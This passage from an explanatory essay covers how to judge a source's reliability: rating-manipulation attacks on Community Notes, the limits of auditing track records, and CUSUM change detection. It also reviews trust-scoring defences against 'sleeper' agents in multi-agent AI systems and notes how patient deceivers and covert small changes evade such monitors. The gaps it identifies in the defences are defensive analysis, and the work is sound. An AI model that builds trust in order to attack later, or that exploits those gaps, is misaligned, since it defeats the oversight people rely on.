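On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. It is designed to stop one political side from winning by numbers alone. The published version predicts each rating like this:

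rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm calculates the viewpoints as numbers from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings to their shared viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people who usually disagree like it, shared viewpoint can't explain their ratings, so the score rises. X shows the note when the score reaches about 0.4.

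Raters have reputations as well. The algorithm calculates a first set of results, drops people whose ratings matched fewer than about two-thirds of them, and calculates again. New volunteers must also show that their ratings tend to match the results before they can write notes.

Requiring raters to earn a reputation keeps out careless raters and clumsy attackers. But a patient attacker can earn a good reputation by agreeing with the majority on obvious notes, then use it to influence the note they care about. Getting a false note shown would still be hard, because the attacker would need accounts that had convincingly behaved like people on both sides. Blocking a true note should be easier, because the algorithm will treat it as partisan if enough accounts that look like members of one side reject it.

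In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters and found that 5% to 20% of them could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The algorithm also suppressed many helpful notes when nobody was attacking it. Real raters may behave differently, and 5% of the raters on a busy topic could mean a lot of accounts. But such an attack would be hard to notice, because most proposed notes never appear.

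## Why a track record is hard to audit

An auditor can bypass fake votes and misleading ratings by checking a source's past claims directly. But even an honest auditor with all 6,000 figures that the shipping site published in three years can tell a freight buyer less than the buyer would like about whether to trust the next one.

### What 300 correct figures show

The auditor can't recount the containers at every port, so they choose 300 figures at random and check those. At the site's usual error rate of 2%, they should find about six mistakes. Suppose the site has become more careful and they find none. If a share p of its figures were still wrong, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss the errors is about:

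(1 − p)^300

The chance of finding no errors is 5% when p is almost 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but nearly 60 of the 6,000 figures could still be false. When no errors turn up, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a good estimate of this upper limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks.

An auditor also learns little from an error rate when a deceiver needs only one lie. The auditor would have to check 5,700 of the 6,000 figures for a 95% chance of finding a single false one.

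Many sources make far fewer checkable claims. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them the following year. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Even if those 69 were a random sample of its forecasting, the true share that it gets fully right could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 60%. At ten predictions a year, it would need 30 years to reach 300.

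### Patient imitators and lucky guessers

Checking more claims gives a better estimate of a site's past accuracy, but the buyer also needs to know about the site's motives. Suppose that 2% of sources like this one are hostile and that none make honest mistakes. The auditor checks 500 of the site's claims and finds them all correct.

If hostile sources lie 1% of the time, one of them would pass all 500 checks with a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.66%. The remaining suspicion is:

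(0.02 × 0.0066) / (0.02 × 0.0066 + 0.98) ≈ 0.00013, or 0.013%

If hostile sources instead wait for an important occasion, like the enemy in Sobel's model, they are certain to pass:

(0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98) = 0.02, or 2%

The same 500 checks can cut the auditor's suspicion by a factor of 150 or leave it unchanged, depending on how patient hostile sources are, and the auditor can't learn that from the record. If half of hostile sources are patient, the suspicion falls to about 1% and stays there, even if the auditor checks another 5,000 claims. An alarm can't detect a patient source before the turn either, because its behaviour hasn't changed.

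A perfect record can also be luck if enough sources were guessing. Imagine 1,024 newsletters that each guess whether traffic at a port will rise or fall in each of the next ten quarters. If both outcomes are equally likely, each newsletter has a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. A buyer who hears about that newsletter may reason that a guesser had less than a 0.1% chance of doing so well. That would be true of a newsletter the buyer had picked in advance, but the buyer heard about this one because of its record.

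A deceiver could guarantee a perfect record by running all 1,024 newsletters, giving each a different sequence of guesses, and then closing every one that made a mistake.

An auditor who can read all of the winner's claims still has this problem, because the evidence is in the newsletters that failed. The auditor has to find out how many failed, or wait for more predictions, since a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right too. The shipping site is less open to this doubt, because nobody gets thousands of container counts right by guessing.

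### The claims that nobody checks

A random sample works only if the auditor can check every item in it. Auditors often rely on checks that other people have already made, and those people don't choose items at random.

Professional fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods. According to figures quoted in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), the American fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes reach a verdict of true or mostly true in only 11% and 29% of their articles, respectively. But people doubt many true claims too. Wack and Warren collected posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Volunteers also wrote 2,981 Community Notes confirming posts in the study, but X never displays notes that confirm a post.

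Selective fact-checking can make a good source look terrible. Suppose fact-checkers examine half of the shipping site's 40 wrong figures a year, but only one in 200 of its 1,960 correct ones. They would find it wrong about 20 times and right about ten. Someone who read only those fact-checks would think the site was wrong two-thirds of the time. A patient deceiver benefits from the opposite problem, because few people ask for checks on figures they don't doubt.

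The claims that get checked are also often unimportant. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 fact-checks by the British charity Full Fact, all about content that AI may have generated or altered. They judged that 66 of the claims had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. Fact-checkers can't always know this beforehand, but a source's behaviour on low-stakes claims may reveal little about what it would do when the stakes are high.

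Some important claims cannot be checked. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that many governments publish no reliable official statistics on some subjects. If 100 of the shipping site's figures concern ports that publish no counts, the auditor's 300 checks must all come from the other 5,900. The 1% limit then doesn't apply to those 100 figures, which may be the ones readers most depend on the site for.

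For other claims, the evidence comes too late, as the port authority's annual count might. A forecast of traffic in 2040 can't count for or against the site until then. Vague claims may never be settled. World Monitor is a company that publishes AI-generated forecasts of world events. In July 2026, its founder reported that 124 of its forecasts had reached a resolution, but that the company had thrown out 92 of them as too vague to judge, leaving 32 to score (Habib, 2026, *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*).

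A source can also mislead people by leaving things out. Suppose container traffic fell by 50,000 at each of four terminals in a port and rose by 10,000 at each of the other six, so the port lost 140,000 overall. If a shipping site publishes only the six increases, an auditor will find that every figure is correct, but readers will think the port is growing. To notice the deception, the auditor has to know enough about the port to tell what an honest site would have published. Even then, the omission may have an innocent explanation, such as four terminals that sent in their figures late.

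### Deleted claims, new owners and borrowed answers

Auditors seldom have everything a source has published. Wack and Warren found that 11.5% of the posts users asked Grok about in January and February 2026 were no longer publicly available by August. People delete posts for many reasons, but deleting mistakes can make a record look much better. If the shipping site removed 30 of its 40 mistakes before an audit, its error rate for the year would appear to be 0.5% instead of 2%.

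In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) analysed a model in which firms can pay a small sum to delete a review. Honest firms always supply good quality and never delete reviews, while opportunists may supply bad quality and then delete the review. Customers see the remaining reviews but not how many were deleted. A clean record is therefore little evidence of honesty unless it's also long, because deletions tend to leave opportunists with shorter records.

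Customers therefore distrust any firm with a short record, including honest new ones. If firms usually last a long time, building a good reputation becomes so slow that even a small share of opportunists can wipe out the benefit of having one. Pei (2025) similarly concluded in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that people who deal with a series of strangers, and can add or remove entries in their own records, will almost never cooperate if they expect to be around for long enough.

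Pei mentions a finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews are positive even though many buyers are dissatisfied. This may be partly because sellers get bad reviews removed, but unhappy buyers may also not write reviews. The shipping site's regular tables give readers some protection because a missing figure leaves a visible gap, while deleting a prediction or comment usually doesn't leave one.

Edits are harder to notice than deletions, and they can happen by accident. World Monitor promised that each forecast would keep its original probability. An audit in October 2026 found that its scoring software had sometimes used a later probability, counted some forecasts more than once, and recorded some outcomes without reading the data that determined them. The company withdrew the scores. It doesn't seem to have been trying to improve its image, since it had published its poor results along with its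 good ones, but nobody could have discovered the errors from the July scorecard alone. An independent archive that saves each claim on the day it appears would reveal later edits, but not scoring mistakes.

A change of owner or author leaves the record intact but makes most of it irrelevant. Suppose a new owner has published 50 figures, all correct, on a site with 6,000 older ones. The older figures are evidence about the previous owner, and perhaps about any staff who stayed. The 50 correct figures only put the new owner's error rate below about 6%. An auditor who hasn't heard about the sale would combine the two records and be far too confident. The same can happen without a sale if the one careful employee who compiled the figures leaves.

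Auditors may also depend on the source they are auditing. If 240 of the 300 checks compare the site's figures with newspapers that copied them from the site, those checks are bound to agree. That leaves only 60 independent checks, which raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 5%. An auditor could discover the copying by tracing each figure to its origin, but that is a separate investigation.

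An AI auditor can have the same problem without anyone noticing, because it may have learned the port figure from the shipping site during training. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. They also asked another AI system, Perplexity, to judge a sample of the same posts. When it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the two systems may have drawn on the same web pages.

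Human auditors often disagree with each other. Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts in which professional fact-checkers agreed only 59.3% of the time. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2022) describes an earlier comparison of two large American fact-checking organisations, which rarely examined the same statements and often disagreed about ambiguous ones. Auditors would probably agree much more often about container counts than about political claims.

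### Past statements without past facts

Sometimes an auditor has a complete list of what a source said but can't find out what was true at the time. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies whether a reputation can mean anything in that situation.

In one model, a long-lived player repeatedly learns something in private and then acts. Other people, who each deal with the player only once, can see all of the player's past actions but not what the player knew. They can therefore learn how often the player takes each action (the marginal distribution), but not whether each action fitted the facts.

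Suppose the shipping site labels 100 ports a year as growing or shrinking, and 50 of them are growing. An honest site labels those 50 as growing, while a corrupt site gives the label to 50 ports that pay for it. If readers never learn the true traffic, they can't tell the two records apart, even after ten years.

Reputation can still discipline the site if honest labelling is strictly better for it than any other way of handing out 50 labels of each kind. Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy with this property "confound-defeating". Suppose every "growing" label earns the site the same amount, and every false label harms it slightly, perhaps by upsetting the staff. Moving a "growing" label from a growing port to a shrinking one creates two false labels and earns the site nothing extra. A site that wants to keep its usual balance of labels will therefore give them honestly, and readers who understand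 its incentives can trust the labels without checking any.

Suppose a shrinking port offers the site more for a "growing" label than the site would lose by publishing two false labels. The site can take the money, label a growing port "shrinking" to balance the count, and still end the year with 50 labels of each kind. The condition no longer holds, and the unchanged totals don't protect anyone from the false labels.

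Another of Luo and Wolitzky's examples is a seafood chef who sees the quality of the day's catch and then decides how carefully to cook it. Customers learn how often the chef has been careful, but not how good the fish was. If care is more worthwhile with good fish, a very patient chef can build a reputation that guarantees earnings of at least about 1.5 a day. If care is more worthwhile with bad fish, perhaps because it disguises the taste, and customers think the chef is very unlikely to be committed to good behaviour, the chef earns almost nothing.

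Whether reputation works also depends on what readers already believe. If they think many sites label half of all ports "growing" without looking at the traffic, a record of 50 labels of each kind won't persuade them that this site is different. Luo and Wolitzky show that reputation can still work if readers consider honest sites sufficiently more likely than these lookalikes, and that it works less well as the lookalikes become more likely.

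Even when reputation works, it doesn't guarantee honesty. Luo and Wolitzky discuss a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and advises judges who never learn which defendants were guilty. A small penalty for accusing innocent people is enough to let a patient prosecutor build a useful reputation. But suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and judges convict when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor then does best with a reputation for recommending 60 convictions, 30 of guilty defendants and 30 of innocent ones.

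The model also repeats the same situation in every period, so it leaves out the unusual week when a large contract depends on one label. Its results may also be fragile, since Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, finds that in a related model a tiny amount of mistaken scepticism among observers can eliminate the benefits of reputation. Real auditors can usually learn some of the facts, so Luo and Wolitzky's problem is most serious for ports that nobody else measures.

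### Automated reliability tracking

AI could make it much cheaper to check a record. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published in December of that year by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a browser tool that would show the track records of public figures and organisations and warn users about unreliable ones. The tool would work in four steps:

1. Collect the source's past public statements.
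2. Take a sample of specific claims, record their dates, and sort them into types such as factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model score them, by comparing factual claims with primary sources, predictions with later events, and promises with what the source did.
4. Combine the scores into a rating for each type of claim, and let users examine the assessments and adjust the method.

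Early prototypes of the tool exist. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how thorough the analysis is. A useful record might contain hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, though the tool could sample from longer records. Many readers could share the same assessment.

Forethought expects people to try to game the ratings by saying only safe, boring things or by deleting claims that turn out badly. The tool would therefore also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It could score a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to treat as reliable, although two users might then see different ratings for the same person.

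The proposal favours separate records for each topic, because a general reputation mixes many qualities and is easier to game. This would help against the online seller who used a rating earned on phone cases to cheat laptop buyers. But each topic's record contains less evidence. If the auditor divides 300 checks equally among 20 topics, a topic with all 15 answers correct could still have an error rate of up to about 18%. Topic records also don't help when a site builds its reputation on port statistics and then lies about a port. Sorting claims by how much depended on them would at least show that the site had never had so much to gain from lying.

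Tracking would help most with the sampling problem. A single false figure among 6,000 has a 95% chance of escaping 300 random checks, but the tool would very likely catch it if it could compare every figure with an independent count. Forethought's estimate covers the cost of running the model but not the cost of counting containers. Where nobody else has counted them, the model has nothing reliable to compare the site's figures with.

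The tool could also reveal lucky guessers if it kept the records of newsletters that had closed, and deletions if it saved claims before anyone removed them. It would miss most omissions, because it scores only what a source has said. It would not detect imitation either, so a patient deceiver would receive the same excellent rating as an honest site. If millions of people used the tool, that rating would make the eventual lie more valuable to the deceiver.

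A later article, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, discusses some dangers of using AI to judge reliability. When AI systems help build and evaluate other AI systems, small errors in the first systems may grow. A tool that people trust early on may also keep their trust after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself. Forethought suggests open tools with records of their reasoning that outsiders can inspect. Outsiders who checked those records could find errors like those in World Monitor's scores.

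### How much a good record is worth

Forethought hopes, more broadly, that tracking would change how people behave. In what it calls a high-honesty equilibrium, most public information is honest and suspected lies are rare enough for someone to investigate, so honesty is the best policy for most sources. The argument is weakest for someone who plans to disappear after one large lie.

Requiring a good track record deters impatient liars and helps readers avoid them. If nine in ten hostile sources are impatient enough to lie in 1% of their claims, 500 correct claims reduce the estimated probability that a source is hostile from 2% to about 0.2%.

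Having to build a track record also makes deception more expensive. If a source loses $200,000 a year publishing accurate shipping figures for three years, a later lie has to earn it more than $600,000 to be profitable. That expense rules out most petty manipulation, but it may not stop a government.

In everyday use, a track record is probably most useful for identifying careless sources. In 300 random checks, a site that gets 2% of its figures wrong should show about six errors and one that gets 10% wrong about 30, a difference far too large to be luck. A freight buyer comparing last month's delays at two ports may not need to know anything about the site beyond its error rate.

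For the large contract, however, checking the figure still makes sense. Suppose a false figure would cost the buyer $50 million, and a hostile site would certainly use the opportunity. At a suspicion of 2%, the expected loss is $1 million. If half of hostile sources are patient, the 500 correct claims reduce the suspicion to 1% and the expected loss to $500,000, which is still far more than the $20,000 cost of having someone count the containers.

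## Detecting a change in one source's behaviour

Counting the containers makes sense before a $50 million decision, but nobody will do it for every figure a source publishes. It takes less work to keep checking a sample of figures for signs that the source has changed. Statisticians call this change detection, and factories have used it for about a century. It works well when a source becomes generally careless or dishonest, but badly when the source tells a single important lie.

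### A running sum of evidence

Change detection starts with a baseline, a measure of how the source normally behaves. For the shipping site, that is its 2% error rate. The monitor also needs a rule for deciding when the site has departed from the baseline. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the earliest rules to Walter Shewhart, whose method raised an alarm whenever one measurement fell outside fixed limits. Because it ignored earlier measurements, it could be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that adds up the evidence from successive measurements.

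Suppose a monitor is looking for a rise in the shipping site's error rate from 2% to 10%. It keeps a running score:

- A false figure is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- A correct figure is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.085.
- The score never falls below zero.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 9.21, it takes six false figures in quick succession to trigger the alarm. About 19 correct figures cancel out the effect of one false figure on the score.

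The floor at zero stops a source from building up credit. Without it, three years of honest figures would bring the shipping site's score down to about −15. If the owner then began to lie, the alarm would take more than two and a half times as long to sound.

### How long an alarm takes

A lower threshold brings faster alarms, but honest mistakes will set it off more often. A standard approximation describes this trade-off:

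delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of checked claims between false alarms. D is the average amount of evidence that each checked claim provides once the source has changed. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an error rate that changes from p₀ to p₁:

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Itkin (2026) explains this intuitively in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. To keep false alarms that rare, the monitor must collect ln(γ) units of evidence, and each claim supplies D units on average.

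Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 checked claims, so that ln(γ) is 9.21. For a rise in errors from 2% to 10%, D is 0.0843 and the delay is about 109 checked claims. If readers check 5% of the figures, the site will publish about 2,200 figures before the alarm, which is more than a year's output. For a rise from 2% to 3%, D is only 0.0022 and the delay is about 4,200 checked claims, or 42 years at 100 checks a year.

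These estimates are too pessimistic. A threshold of 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 checked claims between false alarms, but in the 10% example the average would be nearer 200,000, so the operator can safely lower the threshold. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that a more precise formula, long used as an approximation, becomes exact under certain conditions as the change gets smaller and false alarms get rarer. The table applies both formulas to the shipping site, with an average of one false alarm per 10,000 checked claims.

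| Error rate rises from 2% to | Checked claims before an alarm, simple formula | Checked claims before an alarm, precise formula | Time at 100 checks a year, precise formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 60 | 7 months |
| 5% | 570 | 240 | 2.4 years |
| 3% | 4,200 | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 2.2% | 93,000 | 4,600 | 46 years |

The bottom row shows the kind of attack Ramtin and colleagues study, in which the adversary knows how often the monitor raises false alarms and makes a change small enough to hide among them. The delay then grows in proportion to γ itself, not its logarithm. For the shipping site, such a change would be only four extra false figures a year. The alarm would take nearly half as long to arrive as an ordinary false alarm, so it would be weak evidence that the site had changed.

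Real monitors can also fall far short of the theory. Itkin tested ways to detect when a language model starts making things up. In theory, a monitor could react after about 1.3 tokens. The better detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they worked, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of cases. They fell short mainly because their scores captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. A CUSUM based on an unsuitable model of the data took 41 tokens.

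Wrong port figures are easier to count, but the baseline can still be wrong. If an auditor finds six errors in 300 checks, the site's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate is 3%, a monitor set for 2% will raise false alarms several times as often as intended.

### One decisive lie

The false port figure adds 1.61 to the score, which isn't enough to set off the alarm even if somebody checks the figure immediately. There is also a 95% chance that nobody checks it, and the port authority's count may come too late. This kind of monitor will therefore never catch a single decisive lie in time.

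A threshold low enough for one false figure to set off the alarm would catch the lie if someone checked it, but it would also set off an alarm for every honest mistake that someone checked. That would mean about two false alarms a year for the shipping site, or 20,000 a year for a system with 10,000 similar sources.

Halme and Koivunen mention a method for detecting temporary changes that maximises the chance of an alarm before the change ends. This could help if the owner falsified figures for several months. But a single false figure gives any method only one observation of the change.

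Monitoring still makes frequent lying less attractive, because an owner can't falsify a tenth of the site's figures for long without the site losing credibility.

### False alarms across thousands of sources

An AI company might monitor 10,000 sources and check 100 claims a year from each, or a million claims in total. At one false alarm per 10,000 claims, the company would get about 100 false alarms a year even if every source were honest. If ten other sources turned hostile and the monitor caught them all, about 100 of the 110 alarms would still be false.

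Somebody therefore has to investigate each alarm before acting on it. If the company automatically dropped every source that set one off, it would lose about 100 honest sources a year. Small specialist sites might be the hardest to replace.

The company could choose a higher threshold. A threshold that made false alarms 100 times rarer would reduce them to about one a year, and would only roughly double the delay in detecting a rise in the error rate to 10%, from about 60 checked claims to about 120.

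It could also use its checks more selectively. Halme and Koivunen review methods for monitors that can't observe everything at once. In one, the monitor follows a single source until its score returns to zero or reaches the threshold, then moves to the next. A variation for the shipping site would be to check 5% of its figures until one proves false, then check every new figure until the score returns to zero. If the error rate had risen to 10%, the alarm would come after about two months instead of seven. An honest site would need about 60 extra checks a year, because its ordinary mistakes would also trigger closer checking.

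This concentrates attention on sources that already look suspicious, so it can miss a patient deceiver who doesn't. As a partial remedy, Halme and Koivunen describe raising the score of every unchecked source slightly at each step, so that even a source with an excellent record is eventually checked again.

### Signs other than accuracy

A source may change in other ways before anyone finds a false claim. All of these changes can also have innocent explanations.

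| What changes | Why it could be a warning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The site starts covering a port involved in a large contract | The contract is news, and readers asked about it |
| Slant | Its mistakes and omissions begin to favour one side | One port supplies more complete data than its rivals |
| Confidence | It drops its usual caveats | A new editor prefers a plainer style |
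| Sourcing | Links to the original data disappear | The data provider has closed or started charging |
| Corrections | It corrects mistakes less often, or more slowly | It has fewer staff, or makes fewer mistakes |
| Ownership | A new company or new people control what it publishes | The old owner has retired |
| Silent edits | Old figures change without a notice | Ports have sent late revisions, or the software has a fault |
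| Different pages for crawlers and people | AI systems receive a figure that human readers never see | Crawlers receive a simplified page or an old saved copy |

Some of these signs would have helped in earlier cases. For example, monitoring ownership could have warned websites about the sale of Polyfill. But when the probabilities in some World Monitor forecasts changed after publication, the cause seems to have been bad software.

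A sign is most useful when hostile sources often show it and honest ones hardly ever do. Suppose that half of hostile sites would show crawlers a different port figure from the one people see, but only one honest site in 1,000 would do so by accident. Finding such a difference would make the odds that the site is hostile 500 times higher. It would add 6.2 to the CUSUM score, almost as much as four false figures. Investigators could find the difference by comparing the two pages, without knowing the true figure. A change of topic would add almost nothing, because honest sites often change topic too.

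Slant can also be informative if the monitor records the direction of each error. An honest site's typing errors should help a port about as often as they hurt it, so the chance of eight in a row all favouring that port is about 1 in 256. An innocent cause could still push every error in the same direction, as when a port changes how it counts containers.

Watching more signs also creates more false alarms. Nine monitors, one for accuracy and one for each sign in the table, would produce about 900 false alarms a year across the 10,000 sources if each were set like the accuracy monitor. Combining the signs into a single score would help, but the signs often have a common cause. A new owner may change the topics, style, staff and data supplier within a month for ordinary business reasons. A score that treated these changes as independent evidence would be far too high.

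The owner of the shipping site can also avoid every sign in the table by publishing the false figure in the usual place and style, and showing it to everyone. These signs are more likely to expose someone who has bought a trusted site and started to change it.

### Errors that matter more

The basic CUSUM score treats a wrong figure for a minor port the same as one that decides a large contract. Suppose 20 of the shipping site's 2,000 figures each year influence a major decision. At its usual error rate, the site should get one of these wrong about every two and a half years. If the owner falsifies three in one year, the site's total errors rise only from 40 to 43, which looks normal. But an honest site has less than a 1% chance of getting three or more of those 20 figures wrong.

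Errors should therefore count for more when the stakes are high, partly because they do more harm and partly because they are more likely to come from a selective deceiver. If the monitor is tuned to detect an owner who falsifies half of the important figures, each false one adds ln(0.50/0.02), or 3.2, to the score. That is twice as much as before, so three close together could set off the alarm.

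Prioritising checks by the stakes may help even more. With 100 random checks a year, readers will check only about one of the 20 important figures. They could instead check all 20 and use the other 80 checks on the rest of the site. If they do this before anyone acts on the figures, they will catch the decisive lie without needing to know whether the source's behaviour has changed.

It is hard to know which figures are important, because the freight buyer knows about its own contract but the company that runs the AI system may not. The buyer could tell its assistant how much depends on the answer, and the assistant could then look for an independent count. Giving important figures heavy weights can also harm honest sources, because one typing error in a week when the figure matters could make a good site look hostile.

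### Slow drift

A deceiver can also change a source so gradually that each step looks normal. Suppose the shipping site overstates a port's monthly growth by half a percentage point, when honest revisions often change its figures by 2%. Comparing each figure with the previous month's won't reveal the error, but after two years the reported traffic will be almost 13% too high. If the monitor keeps recalculating its baseline from the latest figures, the baseline will rise with them.

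*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) analyses a similar problem in distributed training, where many computers, some of which may be hostile, calculate changes to a shared model and send them to a central server. Common defences compare the changes that arrive in the same round and limit the influence of unusual ones, for example by taking the median.

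Honest workers' results vary naturally, so hostile workers can hide small pushes within that variation. If they always push in the same direction, the effects add up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that doesn't track individual workers from round to round can fail in this way. On some simple training problems, it never reaches the best solution, however long it runs. The remaining error grows with the proportion of hostile workers and the amount of natural variation.

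Their remedy is to average each worker's contributions over time. Suppose honest contributions typically vary by 1 in either direction, and a hostile worker adds a push of 0.1. Nobody could detect the push in one round, but over 2,500 rounds the variation in a simple average shrinks to about 0.02, a fifth of the push. An auditor could similarly compare the shipping site's figures with a fixed starting point, or with the port authority's total for the whole period.

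The comparison with web sources is imperfect. The server can compare the honest workers in this model because they all estimate the same thing, but the shipping site may be the only one that counts containers at a small port. The remedy also assumes that the same workers are hostile throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers could be hostile in each round, no method would be certain to reach the best solution.

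*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) examines workers that switch between honest and hostile behaviour, and warns that history may then become unreliable. For example, a worker's earlier misconduct can still affect its results after it has become honest. The paper's method therefore usually relies on a short stretch of history. A source that turns dishonest poses the opposite problem, because years of honest figures can outweigh a few recent lies. A monitor needs a long history to detect slow drift and a short one to detect a sudden change. It could use both, but running two tests would also produce more false alarms.

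### Trust scores for teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to build similar monitors for teams of AI agents, where one hostile agent can mislead the others. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, describe a defence against "sleeper agents", which behave well and gain trust before they attack. Each agent has a trust score:

trust = safe evidence / (safe evidence + unsafe evidence)

A language model checks each instruction that one agent sends another and passes doubtful ones to a jury of trusted agents. An unsafe instruction affects an agent's trust score much more than a safe one. If the score falls below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a clean copy.

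Across four agent frameworks and five language models, DynaTrust blocked an average of 92.4% of the attacks that the models hadn't already refused, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence. A stricter system that isolated agents after one failed check blocked slightly more attacks (94.8%), but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2% for DynaTrust.

The attackers in these tests didn't wait to build up trust before attacking, however. Li and colleagues mixed harmless tasks and attacks at random in a ratio of five to one. In a longer case study, a hostile agent made 20 attacks in 100 turns. Trust in the agent had dropped at turn 7, but the system didn't remove it until turn 69.

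The formula could also protect an agent with a long good record because, unlike CUSUM, it lets an agent save up credit. If each unsafe instruction counts ten times as much as a safe one, an agent with ten safe instructions falls below 0.3 after three unsafe ones, but an agent with 1,000 safe instructions would need 234. A highly trusted agent also gets more influence over other agents, because the system chooses jurors partly by trust score and gives trusted jurors more weight.

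*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects bad messages by measuring how a language model distributes its attention when it reads them. Six small classifiers use these measurements to look for problems such as factual errors, bias and faulty logic. In the main tests, the system caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged about 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. It removed an agent if it had flagged more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries. This rule removed every hostile agent and no honest ones.

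He et al. argue that the system would also withstand camouflage, in which an agent behaves well at first to gain trust. They reason that the message filter would catch the harmful messages and that the agent's record would expose it once its behaviour changed. But they didn't test this. An agent could have three-quarters of its messages flagged without being removed, and one that sent a single harmful message in 20 would have a record much like an honest agent's. Detection would then depend on the filter recognising that message. The factual classifier flagged a third of messages that had no factual error, so the system sends uncertain cases to another model with access to Google Search. That model might well find the shipping site's false port figure and accept it.

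*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent five trust scores, including one for accuracy and one for cooperation, and combines them so that a high score can't make up for a very low one. In one simulation, an agent was reliable in every respect for 80 steps. Its accuracy then fell from about 90% to 30%, but it remained as cooperative as before. Using the combined score, the system withdrew the agent's access to high-risk tools after an average of 3.1 steps. A system that tracked only cooperation would have left the agent's access unchanged.

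Nipu and colleagues also give older evidence less weight, so an agent can't build up unlimited credit. But their simulation assumes the system can check the agent's accuracy at every step, whereas readers check one in 20 of the shipping site's figures. The speed of the response is also a little worrying, because with the simulation's settings even three wrong answers in a row would lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.65. This suggests that the agent was close to losing access while it was still reliable, and that an unlucky honest agent might lose it too.

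A sudden fall to 30% accuracy is also nearly the opposite of what a patient deceiver would do. None of the three studies tested an agent that completes thousands of tasks honestly and then attacks once, on the task where it can do the most harm. Such a test should measure the damage done as well as the share of attacks blocked. When Li and colleagues switched off the part of DynaTrust that tracks each agent's history, it still blocked about 80% of attacks. A patient agent's history contains nothing bad before its first attack, so 80% may be a better estimate of how often the system would block such an agent, which would leave one in five decisive attacks to succeed.

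## Detecting coordination between sources

A freight buyer who doubts the shipping site can look for the same figure in other sources. This works even against a patient deceiver if those sources got the figure independently. If one person runs them all, or they all copied one page, their agreement adds no evidence.

### Why agreement needs independence

Two people who separately count a set of containers will sometimes make mistakes, but rarely the same one, so when they agree they are probably right. Five outlets that reprint one person's count will agree whether it is right or wrong, so they should be treated as one source.

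Copying is normal in journalism. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared standard text, such as a login notice.

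AI systems often treat copies of a report as confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed models reports containing false claims about invented people, so the models had almost no other evidence. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. When a note explained that all three were reprints of one story, phi4 still accepted 82%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none.

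One actor can make a claim appear to have several independent sources by publishing it under different names, as a Sybil attacker votes from several accounts. In June 2026, members of an online forum did this with an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *When the Internet Lies to AI* reports that DuckDuckGo's search assistant presented the story as fact, relying on Reddit posts and a fake local news site.

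### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

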